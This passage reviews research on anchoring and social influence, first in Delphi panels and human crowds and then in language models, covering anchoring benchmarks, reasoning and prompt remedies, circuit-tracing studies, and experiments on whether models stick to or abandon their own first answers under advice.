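Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Dalkey's results suggest that this is too strong for factual questions. It is more plausible for the long-range forecasts that made the method popular. Results from students who partly remember facts about telephones are weak evidence about experts predicting technology decades ahead, and it may take decades to learn whether a panel's second-round forecasts were better than its first.

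### Who moves, and whether reasons help

If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the group's mean, the mean would not change. Feedback can improve the mean only if the less accurate people move more.

Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it, and found that the holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. Suppose half of a panel averages 350 for the jar of 410 disks and keeps its answers, while the other half averages 200. If the second half moves up to 240, the panel's mean rises from 275 to 295, although nobody has learned anything new about the jar. If the holdouts had been the less accurate half, the same process would have made the group's answer worse.

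The holdouts may have kept their estimates because they tended to be near the median, where the feedback gave them little reason to change, rather than because they knew they were right. A better test is to compare people at the same distance from the median. Dalkey did this and found that those further from the truth still moved further. Almost fifty years later, Becker and colleagues also found that people with larger initial errors tended to make larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.25 after holding constant the gap between people's own estimates and the average they saw.

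So people have some sense of how much to trust their first estimate, but only a weak one. In Dalkey's data, the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer, and the conclusion was that the groups had converged too much. The proposed remedy was to tell panellists only their percentile in the group, so that they would learn whether their estimate was unusually high or low without seeing a number to copy.

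Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, devised a method that identifies the people who resist influence and uses their answers to build a better group estimate. The method depends on resistance being a sign of knowledge, so it would select the wrong people on a question where the most stubborn are also the most mistaken.

Results are mixed when organisers also feed back the reasons behind the estimates. Reasons ought to be more useful than a median, since they can include facts that others lack and help people judge whether an outlier knows something. Dalkey had people whose estimates fell outside the middle half write down their reasons and gave summaries to the whole group, while a control group received only medians and quartiles. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate or increase the improvement between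 rounds.

Gürçay and colleagues cite two more favourable studies. Best (1974) found that panels were more accurate with both reasons and statistics than with statistics alone. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that either kind of feedback was better than none, which is a weaker result because it doesn't show that reasons help more than medians.

Dalkey's procedure may have been an unfair test of whether sharing reasons helps. Only people with unusual answers explained themselves, so a well-informed person near the median had no chance to say why the middle was right. The effect of reasons also depends on the question. They can help when one member knows a relevant fact, but they add little when everyone is guessing from the same vague impressions.

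Changing the form of the first answer looked more promising, but only in an experiment without a control group. Dalkey asked 30 people for a low, a middle and a high figure, and the median of the middle figures improved on 10 of 20 questions and worsened on only one, the largest improvement in the series. Perhaps people who have stated a range feel less bound to a single number. A similar experiment with a control group produced no statistically significant advantage.

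### The dispute over social influence

Delphi's designers assumed that people should see the group's estimates at some point. Lorenz and colleagues challenged this with an experiment on 144 students in Zurich, who worked in groups of 12 and were paid for accuracy. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. On two questions they saw only their own previous answer. On another two they also saw the group's average, and on the remaining two they saw everybody's estimates from all earlier rounds.

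Students' estimates became much less diverse whenever they saw other people's, but the error of the group's combined answer did not fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range. In a group of 12, the best possible result is six estimates on each side of the truth. Seeing others' estimates reduced the number on the smaller side by about one, while the students became more confident.

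Part of this result depends on the group average shown to students, which was an arithmetic mean that a few enormous guesses could inflate. Across all the first estimates of the number of murders, the median was 170 and the mean was 838, while the true number was 198. For Switzerland's population density, the median was 130 people per square kilometre, the mean was 2,644 and the true figure was 184. Students who saw the average therefore often saw a bad outside anchor. It happened to do little harm, because typical estimates were too low and the inflated average drew them upwards. A Delphi panel that feeds back medians would avoid the problem. But diversity also fell when students saw the full list of estimates, so the choice of average can't explain the whole result.

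Becker and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures and estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered once alone and then revised twice. In "decentralised" networks of 40 people, everyone saw the average estimate of four others. In "centralised" networks, one person saw the average of the other 39, and those 39 saw only that one person's estimate. Control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

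The table gives the average error of the group mean, in standard deviations of people's first answers. For centralised networks, it separates questions by whether the central person's estimate lay on the same side of the group mean as the truth.

| Group | First estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
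| Centralised, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Twelve of the 13 decentralised networks improved. The control groups hardly changed, so the gain probably did not come just from having longer to think.

Letting everyone see one person's estimate is risky. In the centralised networks, error rose or fell depending on which side of the group mean that estimate happened to be. Choosing a good estimator for the central position would have been hard, because accuracy on one type of question was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on another.

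In a dissertation that includes this study, Becker (2018) argues that Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the expected size. That is plausible, since their groups' error did fall slightly. The two experiments also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Even where social influence improves a group's answer, it makes the group look more certain than it should be. In the decentralised networks, the error of the mean fell by 11%, while the spread of estimates fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. The error was about 0.7 times the spread before people saw each other's answers and 1.1 times the spread afterwards. In 1968, Dalkey had also found that groups' errors grew relative to their spread after feedback.

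Gürçay and colleagues had students converse rather than exchange only numbers. Groups of 8 to 10 chatted online for 90 seconds, and then each student made a second estimate privately. Accuracy improved significantly on 12 of 16 questions after the chat, and on none when students worked alone. For the Earth's circumference, the typical error in groups whose members earned money for their own accuracy fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100. An improvement that large suggests somebody knew roughly the right answer and told the others.

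These are individual errors, and the spread of estimates fell on more than 80% of the questions. As the jar example shows, convergence alone can reduce individual errors. The results are good evidence that discussion helps participants, but weaker evidence that it improves the group's combined estimate.

Later work has asked when influence helps or hurts, rather than whether it is good or bad in general. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to argue that this depends on a group's initial diversity and accuracy. Simoiu and colleagues gathered more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions for *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*. According to the summary in *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision*, they found that communication helped crowds in some cases and hurt them in others.

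Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

Becker and colleagues' questions show one way this can happen. When people estimate a count, a few very high guesses usually pull the mean above the median, and most people guess too low. In the decentralised networks, moving from the median towards the mean meant moving towards the true answer for 21 of the 24 sets of count estimates. For percentages, which can't go above 100, it did so for only 18 of 35, about what chance would give.

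## Language models shown a number from outside

The figures in a Delphi panel carry some information about the answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement towards them is bias. Experiments on language models can separate bias from the use of information more cleanly. A researcher can ask a model the same question in hundreds of fresh contexts, change only one number in the prompt, and choose a number that carries no information about the answer.

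The standard experiment uses three versions of each question: without an anchor, with a low anchor and with a high anchor. The anchoring index is calculated from the answers to the last two, and the first shows what the model answers without an anchor. Some experiments use only one anchor. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg and colleagues had models estimate a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale, either straight away or after comparing it with a given value. Results from a single anchor are harder to interpret, because a model that answers higher after any comparison question would seem to be drawn towards a high anchor.

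Numbers also differ in how much a sensible reader would use them. A slot machine's result is useless for estimating a pelican's weight. But if a question asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, a reader might reasonably guess that its writer picked a figure near the truth.

### Early experiments with GPT-4

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three models that are now outdated, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on 62 questions from a prediction game. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 p.m. and gave the previous Sunday's figure of 68°F. Two other versions of the question added someone's prediction, 60°F in one and 76°F in the other. Each model answered every version 30 times.

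The answers nearly always moved in the direction of the added hint. Only 11 of 162 differences between the high-hint and low-hint answers went in the opposite direction. Lou and Sun then asked the model to reason step by step, to think about principles, to ignore the hint, or to reflect on its answer, but none of these simple remedies was sufficient. They recommended giving the model hints from many angles instead, so that no single figure dominates.

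Much of this movement may have been sensible, because many of the hints were useful facts, such as Tesla's lowest and highest share price on the previous Tuesday. In 78 of 108 tests without the extra hint, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave practically the same number all 30 times, so even a tiny shift could be statistically significant. The instruction to ignore the hint failed, which is better evidence of a problem, because a model told to disregard a figure has no good reason to use it.

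### From small models to recent ones

Huang and colleagues' SynAnchors, the question set with the fjords and the pelican, covers more models and includes unrelated numbers. It has 60 questions that come with a comparison, like the one about fjords, and 40 that follow an unrelated number. The models usually answered each version 100 times. Huang and colleagues counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. They counted a question with an unrelated number as anchored if the answers differed significantly from those given without the number, and by more than 20% on average. The table shows eight of their 11 models.

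| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Questions affected by an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning on | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
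| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |

Larger models generally did better, and unrelated numbers had less effect on them than comparison questions did. But the last column measures distraction more than anchoring, because Huang and colleagues used the size of the difference between answers with and without the number, ignoring its direction. A model that gave lower pelican weights after seeing a high slot-machine number would still count as affected. Models whose answers vary a lot from run to run also score higher on this measure, even if the number has no effect.

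Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided that noise by reading the models' probabilities instead of sampling their answers. The prompts imitated the wheel-of-fortune experiment, with questions about what percentage of UN members were, for example, Asian or French-speaking countries. For each anchor, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average. This average can show an anchor's effect even when the most likely answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives the answer 25 a probability of 0.6 and the answer 40 a probability of 0.4, for an average of 31. If a high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the average rises to 31.75, although 25 is still the most likely answer.

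The averages mostly moved towards the anchors, but how far they moved varied widely between the six models. All six were small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Valencia-Clavijo excluded the original question about African countries from the overall results because the models might have memorised the famous experiment.

The best evidence on recent models comes from Jhang, who used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors were all wrong by a factor of 1.5, and Jhang described them either as random ("irrelevant" in the table) or as coming from a reliable source ("informative"). The table gives the logarithmic anchoring index when models answered with a single number, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

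| Model and reasoning setting | Irrelevant anchor | Informative anchor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
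| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The three commercial models barely moved towards numbers presented to them as random, far less than the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6. The models had already learned many of the answers, which may explain part of the gap. In a small pilot, Jhang classed 70% to 85% of the commercial models' estimates without an anchor as known answers, so he dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini.

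Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol knows 80% of the answers and ignores the anchor on those questions. If its anchoring index is 0.4 on the other 20%, its average index is only 0.08, which is inside the confidence interval in the table. The experiment therefore can't rule out anchoring as strong as in humans on questions where GPT-6.1 Sol has to guess. For Sonnet, which knew 70% of the answers in the pilot, the same calculation gives 0.12, slightly above the interval.

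Assuming that the pilot is a fair guide, both models gave up correct answers when an informative anchor from a supposedly reliable source contradicted them. If GPT-6.1 Sol had moved only on the 20% of questions it didn't know, its average index could not have exceeded 0.20 without overshooting the anchors, but it was 0.43. Sonnet's was 0.49, above the 0.30 that its unknown questions could produce. This may be anchoring or misplaced trust, depending on how much trust the description of the source justified, but the final estimate is worse either way. A model's own earlier answer is also a plausible figure on the right topic, so the low indices for random numbers are little reassurance that it won't act as an anchor.

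The results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too uncertain to show much. The logarithm of the ratio between the anchors is only 0.81. If a model happens to answer 1,000 after the low anchor and 10,000 after the high one, its index for that question is

ln 10 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.8

A few wild guesses of this kind can swamp any effect of the anchors when the average covers 50 questions.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

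If an anchor works through a quick first impression, a model that reasons at length before answering might correct for it. The two reasoning models in SynAnchors had the lowest overall anchoring rates, at 22% and 25% of all questions. Jhang also cites a 2025 study by Takenami and colleagues that found less anchoring among reasoning models in simulated price negotiations.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had a rate of 27%. With only about 100 questions, a gap of two to five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The models also differed in size and training. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires varying its length while keeping the model the same.

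Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tried to do so with 12,350 calls to seven models. The questions were management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, with five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the models chose from numbered options. The score for a scenario was

bias score = (average choice in the biased version − average choice in the plain version) ÷ (number of options − 1)

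with the sign set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. The average score for anchoring was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. This isn't an anchoring index, because it doesn't divide by the distance between anchors.

Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and it appeared in all seven models. For four others, including loss aversion and the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, every model on average showed the opposite of the human bias. Availability, the tendency to judge things more likely when examples come easily to mind, had no reliable effect.

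Kraishan found that none of the six biases, including anchoring, reliably rose or fell with the amount of reasoning. Across all six, the reasoning models' shifts were 0.031 larger than those of their non-reasoning counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074).

Only five of the 30 scenarios test anchoring, so the overall comparison mostly measures other biases, and the separate anchoring test could miss a moderate improvement. The amount of reasoning also varied less than planned. Kraishan set limits on reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 couldn't switch reasoning off and often ignored the lowest limit. The best-controlled comparisons are therefore between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens of it.

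Both sets of results may be right, because the experiments used different questions. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact or work out a quantity from things it knows, which gives it an alternative to the anchor. A management scenario that calls for a judgement may offer nothing to recall or calculate. This would explain why reasoning models did somewhat better on SynAnchors' largely factual questions but not on Kraishan's, though neither experiment tested the explanation directly.

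Jhang's two Gemini settings come closer to a fair test on factual questions because they use the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The index for irrelevant anchors was almost the same at both settings, but it was already so close to zero that more reasoning could hardly lower it. With the "reliable" source, the index fell from 0.22 at the low setting to 0.01 at the high one. More reasoning may have made Gemini rely more on its own knowledge. That helped here because the source was always wrong, but it would have reduced its accuracy if the source had been right.

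### Prompts meant to cancel the number

Kraishan also tested a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Average anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, about 9% of the original effect. The reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

Huang and colleagues tried stronger measures against anchoring on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without any remedy, Llama's answers were anchored on 34.7% of questions and Qwen's on 40.0%. Asking the models to think carefully raised these rates slightly, to 36.8% and 43.0%, and giving them an extra turn to improve their answer raised them to 38.4% and 48.0%. Additional training on conversations without the bias lowered the rates by only one to three percentage points.

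The most promising method had the model set out a standard for judging the question before it answered. This cut Llama's rate to 24.7% but left Qwen's at 40.8%. Qwen's rate fell from 43.3% to 34.5% on comparison questions but rose from 35.0% to 50.0% on questions with unrelated numbers. A prompt that helps one model with one kind of anchor may therefore have no effect, or even do harm, with another model or another kind of anchor.

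Jhang tested whether asking models for five weighted estimates and averaging them would reduce anchoring. Qwen3-8B's index for irrelevant anchors fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Five estimates in one response are also a poor substitute for five independent ones, because the first number is already in the model's context when it writes the second.

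A prompt can also reduce copying without improving the answer. In a later experiment with four models, including Qwen3-8B, Jhang asked for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. For problems stated in percentages, the share of responses that repeated a number from the question fell from 31% to 1%. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since 80 can't be an answer on a scale that stops at 13. When the answers were converted back to percentages, their average error was 6.8 points higher.

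### How the number reaches the answer

Huang and colleagues also traced the effect of an anchor inside a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, using activation patching. This method runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one. It then repeats the corrupted run, but restores the internal values from the normal run for one word at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, those values matter to that answer.

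The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the first half of the network's layers. Restoring the model's own reply to the comparison question had almost no effect, which suggests the anchoring came from the number in the question rather than from the model's first judgement about it. But the analysis covered only ten questions, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them.

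Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested four models on 100 questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of each with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. The prompt began with a slot machine landing on a low or high number, the anchor. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. Each question had nine numerical options, including the correct answer and both anchors.

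The options ran from about the low anchor to the high one, so adding the average shifts towards each anchor gives a rough anchoring index. The index is about 0.25 for Qwen and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version, but only 0.08 and 0.09 for the two Llama models. An unrelated number can therefore substantially affect a small model's answers. Some of this effect may be a general preference for options that match text in the prompt, since the anchor was always one of the options.

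To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues used the scores that a model assigns to the options before converting them into probabilities:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

A lower m means that the anchor competes more strongly with the correct answer. The researchers ranked the connections between the network's components by their estimated influence on m. They then gave the top-ranked connections their values from the control prompt and everything else its values from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the anchor's effect on m disappeared.

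Selecting connections removed 92% to 97% of the anchor's effect, averaged over selections of different sizes. Selecting whole components by the same method removed only 60% to 71%. The anchor's influence seems to travel through particular connections, and is harder to attribute to a few "biased" components.

Low and high anchors worked through much the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections selected with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered more than switching anchors did. When Owusu and colleagues kept 5% of the connections in the original Qwen model, the set selected from that model removed 92% of the low anchor's effect, but the set selected from the instruction-tuned version removed only 29%. A repair made inside a model might therefore stop working after further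 training.

The two studies agree less about where in the network anchoring happens. Owusu and colleagues found most of the influence in the early layers of the Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that anchoring is a shallow effect may therefore apply to Llama but not to language models in general. Both studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The connections that carry the effect in a multiple-choice test may also differ from those that matter when a model writes its own number.

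Owusu and colleagues also describe an earlier behavioural study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that a model's susceptibility to anchoring depends more on its confidence than on its accuracy. Models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, and could be swayed when they were unsure, even if their answers were accurate.

Anchors may move uncertain models more than confident ones because of how models turn scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two options, and an anchor raises the score of one by one point. That option's probability rises from 50% to 73% if the model was evenly divided, but only from 2% to about 5% if the model was confident in the other option.

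Trivia questions are an easy test of whether recent models resist anchoring, because the models answer many of them with high confidence. Anchoring is more likely to matter for forecasts and risk estimates, where a model can't recall the answer and may have little confidence in any particular number.

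## Language models shown or not shown their own first answer

When someone asks a model to reconsider, its first answer is usually in the context, as a slot machine's number or a reference figure might be. Unlike a person, a model can be asked the same question again with no trace of its first answer.

Kumaran and colleagues varied whether a model could see its first answer when it answered a second time. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, and the model chose correctly about 75% of the time. A second prompt repeated the question and showed either Gemma's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also described another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This model's answer was either the same as Gemma's, the other option, or replaced by "xx".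 Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers ran each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

Psychologists can't run this comparison on people, because people remember their first answer and how sure they felt. If researchers never ask for a first answer, they have nothing to compare the final one with. Kumaran and colleagues could run the comparison on Gemma because they read its confidence from its probabilities, without asking it to state that confidence, and could then hide the first answer from the model.

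### Too stubborn or too deferential

The table shows how often Gemma's final answer differed from its first. When Gemma wasn't shown its first answer, a "change of mind" means only that the two answers differed. Excess confidence is Gemma's final confidence in its first answer minus that of an ideal Bayesian observer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Advice | Changed, answer shown | Changed, answer hidden | Excess confidence, shown | Excess confidence, hidden |
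|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% | 0.210 | 0.001 |
| Agrees | 0% | near 0% | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% | 0.086 | −0.300 |
| All three | 13.1% | 32.5% | – | – |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

Without advice, Gemma switched answers in about one trial in eight when it couldn't see its first answer, and never when it could. Keeping the first answer doesn't make the model less accurate, since a fresh draw from the same probabilities is right no more often. Choice-supportive bias shows more clearly in the confidence figures. When Gemma could see its first answer, it was 21 points more confident than it should have been, even though a letter drawn from its own probabilities gave it no new information about the city's latitude. Its confidence was almost exactly right when the letter was hidden.

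When advice opposes its first answer, an ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If Gemma were 75% confident on every question, it should switch when the adviser's accuracy was 80%, 90% or 100%, which is half of these trials. Letting its confidence vary around 75% barely changes that figure. By this rough calculation, Gemma switched too rarely when it was shown its first answer (39% of trials) and far too often when it wasn't (85%).

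Gemma's deference was most obvious with poor advisers. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip, as the prompt stated, so its advice should never change an answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma still switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the cut-offs were 92% and 96%, where an ideal observer's would have been 60% and 70%. Gemma switched nearly every time below these cut-offs and abruptly stopped switching above them.

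When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lost on average about 2.6 times as much confidence after opposing advice as it should have. In the earlier example, where an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees with a model that is 75% confident, the model's confidence should fall by 19 points. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave it at about 27%, so the model would switch when it should narrowly have kept its answer.

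Agreeing advice raised Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as much as it should have, and Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the model overweights opposition but not support. That contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because confidence can't rise above 100%. Suppose a model treats every piece of advice as if three independent advisers had given it. If it starts 75% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate, its confidence will fall to 19% after disagreement and rise to 97% after agreement. The fall is 3.0 times the correct size and the rise only 1.8 times, although the model overweights both kinds of advice equally. With a 90% accurate adviser, even a rise to 100% would be only 1.2 times the correct size. The ceiling weakens the claim that Gemma overweights only opposition, but not the evidence that it gave way too easily.

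When Gemma saw both its own answer and a disagreement, its stubbornness and deference partly cancelled. After adjusting for the boost from seeing its answer, Gemma still gave the disagreement about twice its proper weight, yet its confidence was only 0.086 too high. Hiding the first answer therefore removes the stubbornness but not the deference it was offsetting. Showing the answer isn't a good cure for deference, though, because errors that cancel on average can still lead to wrong decisions on individual questions.

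### What the follow-up experiments rule out

Copying alone doesn't explain why the model keeps its first answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with even numbers, the model abandoned a planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, but its own answer in only 8.8%. The model always answered the question correctly by itself, yet it kept the planted answer in about a quarter of trials, and whenever it changed its own answer, the new one was wrong.

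Another possible explanation is that models rely more on what is in the prompt, such as their first answer, than on what they learned in training, such as facts about real cities. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with random four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was there too. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials with the answer shown and 33.2% with it hidden. This gap of 16 points is close to the original gap of 19. The two effects do not differ significantly according to the main text, but the new one is significantly smaller according to a figure caption. The preference for written information therefore can't be the main cause, although the model may still use one nearby letter more easily than a number in a long list.

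The relabelling experiment provides the most direct evidence on commitment. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, Gemma switched to a different answer in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that Gemma had been sticking specifically to its own answer.

However, the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the original prompt had no such remark about Gemma's own answer. The experiment therefore changed both the author of the answer and its apparent reliability. A cleaner version would describe both authors as equally accurate or not mention accuracy at all.

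In their last follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether these patterns were limited to questions about latitudes. They fitted an equation to Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia questions, predicting its final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice and whether it could see its first answer. Seeing the answer had an effect large enough to raise confidence from 50% to about 80%. The same equation, without refitting, closely predicted the model's behaviour on multiple-choice school mathematics problems. The biases therefore extend beyond two-option questions and factual recall, but the equation's good fit doesn't show what causes them.

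### Does it matter whose answer it is?

Later experiments disagree about how much authorship matters. In *Who Flips?*, models changed their answers more often when a counterargument was labelled as their own work, which supports an ownership effect. The increase was 18.7 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B and 7.0 in GPT-5.1, but only 0.9 in Gemma 4 26B, a newer relative of the model that Kumaran and colleagues studied. The models could also see the answer they had just given, so both the answer and the counterargument appeared to be their own. The label may therefore have weakened their commitment to the first answer as well as strengthening the argument against it.

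Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found no sign of an ownership effect in ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small set of documents. Each received notes on ten unproductive earlier search steps, described either as "the work you have done so far" or as a previous assistant's notes. The description did not detectably change how often the models switched to a more productive line of search. The largest gap, 8 points in Qwen3-Next, was the reverse of an ownership effect, since the model switched less often when the notes were described as another assistant's.

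The notes contained steps rather than an answer, so there was no conclusion for a model to stick to. The label probably also had little room to matter, since in a related comparison eight of nine models still switched in more than 80% of trials after a fruitless search. The content of the earlier work did matter. Compared with an equally long record of irrelevant searches, the fruitless one reduced switching in eight of the nine models, and Qwen3-Next's rate fell from 87% to 23.5%. Past work can therefore make a model less likely to leave a failing approach, whoever appears to have done that work.

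Xiao and Yu also had models state a hypothesis of their own before searching. Doing so had smaller and less consistent effects than a wrong guess from the user, which lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 points. But the fictional setting gave the models no basis for a hypothesis, and they may commit less to a blind guess than to an answer they have some reason to believe.

An earlier study of model agents, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), may help explain these differences. It found that choice-supportive bias depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and on how much of the context was preserved. The bias grew when agents perceived themselves to be in control, and it may be weaker in larger models.

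### Other models and missing reasoning

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude experiment with larger models. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the researchers gave them harder ones with the two latitudes closer together.

| Model | Changed under opposing advice, answer shown | Changed under opposing advice, answer hidden | Excess confidence without advice, shown | Excess confidence without advice, hidden |
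|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 0.144 | −0.079 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 0.136 | −0.154 |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | – | – |

Without advice, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its first answers when it was shown them and 35.2% when they were hidden. When advice opposed its first answers, it changed most of them in both conditions, and showing it those answers did almost nothing to prevent changes.

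GPT-4o's deference is harder to measure than Gemma 3 12B's. When its answer was hidden and an adviser disagreed with it, GPT-4o's confidence was 0.312 too low. But it was 0.154 too low even without advice, so about half of the shortfall may come from being asked again. Gemma 3 12B had no shortfall without advice, which makes it the clearest case of overweighting. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed, and Kumaran and colleagues didn't analyse it further.

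All the models that showed the bias date from 2024 or early 2025. Kumaran and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing Biases underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*, with the same two main conclusions.

The latitude prompts asked for a letter and no explanation, so hiding the answer removed no reasoning that the model could have used. But this makes the task unlike most real revision, in which a model can check the reasoning behind its first answer for mistakes. The exception is o1-preview, which reasons before it answers but was given only its final letter when asked again. If its original reasoning was sound, keeping the answer was partly sensible, so its tendency to do so is weaker evidence of bias than Gemma's.

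A newer study, Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), showed models their earlier answers, along with the reasoning if they were reasoning models, but had no condition in which the first answer was hidden. The models then either kept the answer or replaced it with "I don't know". On one set of trivia questions, four models without extended reasoning withdrew between 9% and 72% of their answers. Models are evidently less tied to a visible answer when they can withdraw it without choosing a different one.

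Kumaran also found that models' stated confidence predicts whether they will keep an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Probabilities read directly from the model predicted both about equally well. The latitude experiment used such probabilities, which makes its confidence results more trustworthy, because stated confidence might partly measure a model's commitment to its answer.

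### Advisers who don't exist

The advisers in the latitude experiment were fictitious, and their answers did not depend on their stated accuracy. In the opposing condition, an adviser described as 90% accurate disagreed with Gemma on every question. Since Gemma was right about 75% of the time and there were only two options, this adviser was right about 25% of the time. The model received each question separately and could not detect this, so comparing it with an observer who trusts the stated accuracy is still fair. But the experiment can't show whether hiding the first answer makes final answers more accurate, because that would require advisers who are right as often as the prompt states.

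Deference may also depend on who the adviser is said to be. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared the influence of a human's answer with that of another language model's answer. When models changed their answers, the odds that they moved towards the human were about 14 times higher if the prompt called that person an expert rather than a friend. They trusted friends less than they trusted the other language model. The figure of 2.6 therefore applies to one kind of adviser, and a human expert might have had a larger effect.

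When a question has only two options, a model that lowers the probability of one must raise the probability of the other, so doubt about its first answer looks the same as deference to the adviser. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) separated the two by using moral questions with answers on a scale. When a cue pointed to a different answer, all eight models took more probability away from their earlier answer than they added to the suggested one. For most models, this difference was small when the suggestion was one or two steps away and large when it was three or more. Some of the apparent deference in the latitude experiment may therefore be general doubt, which would have spread to other answers if there had been more than two options.

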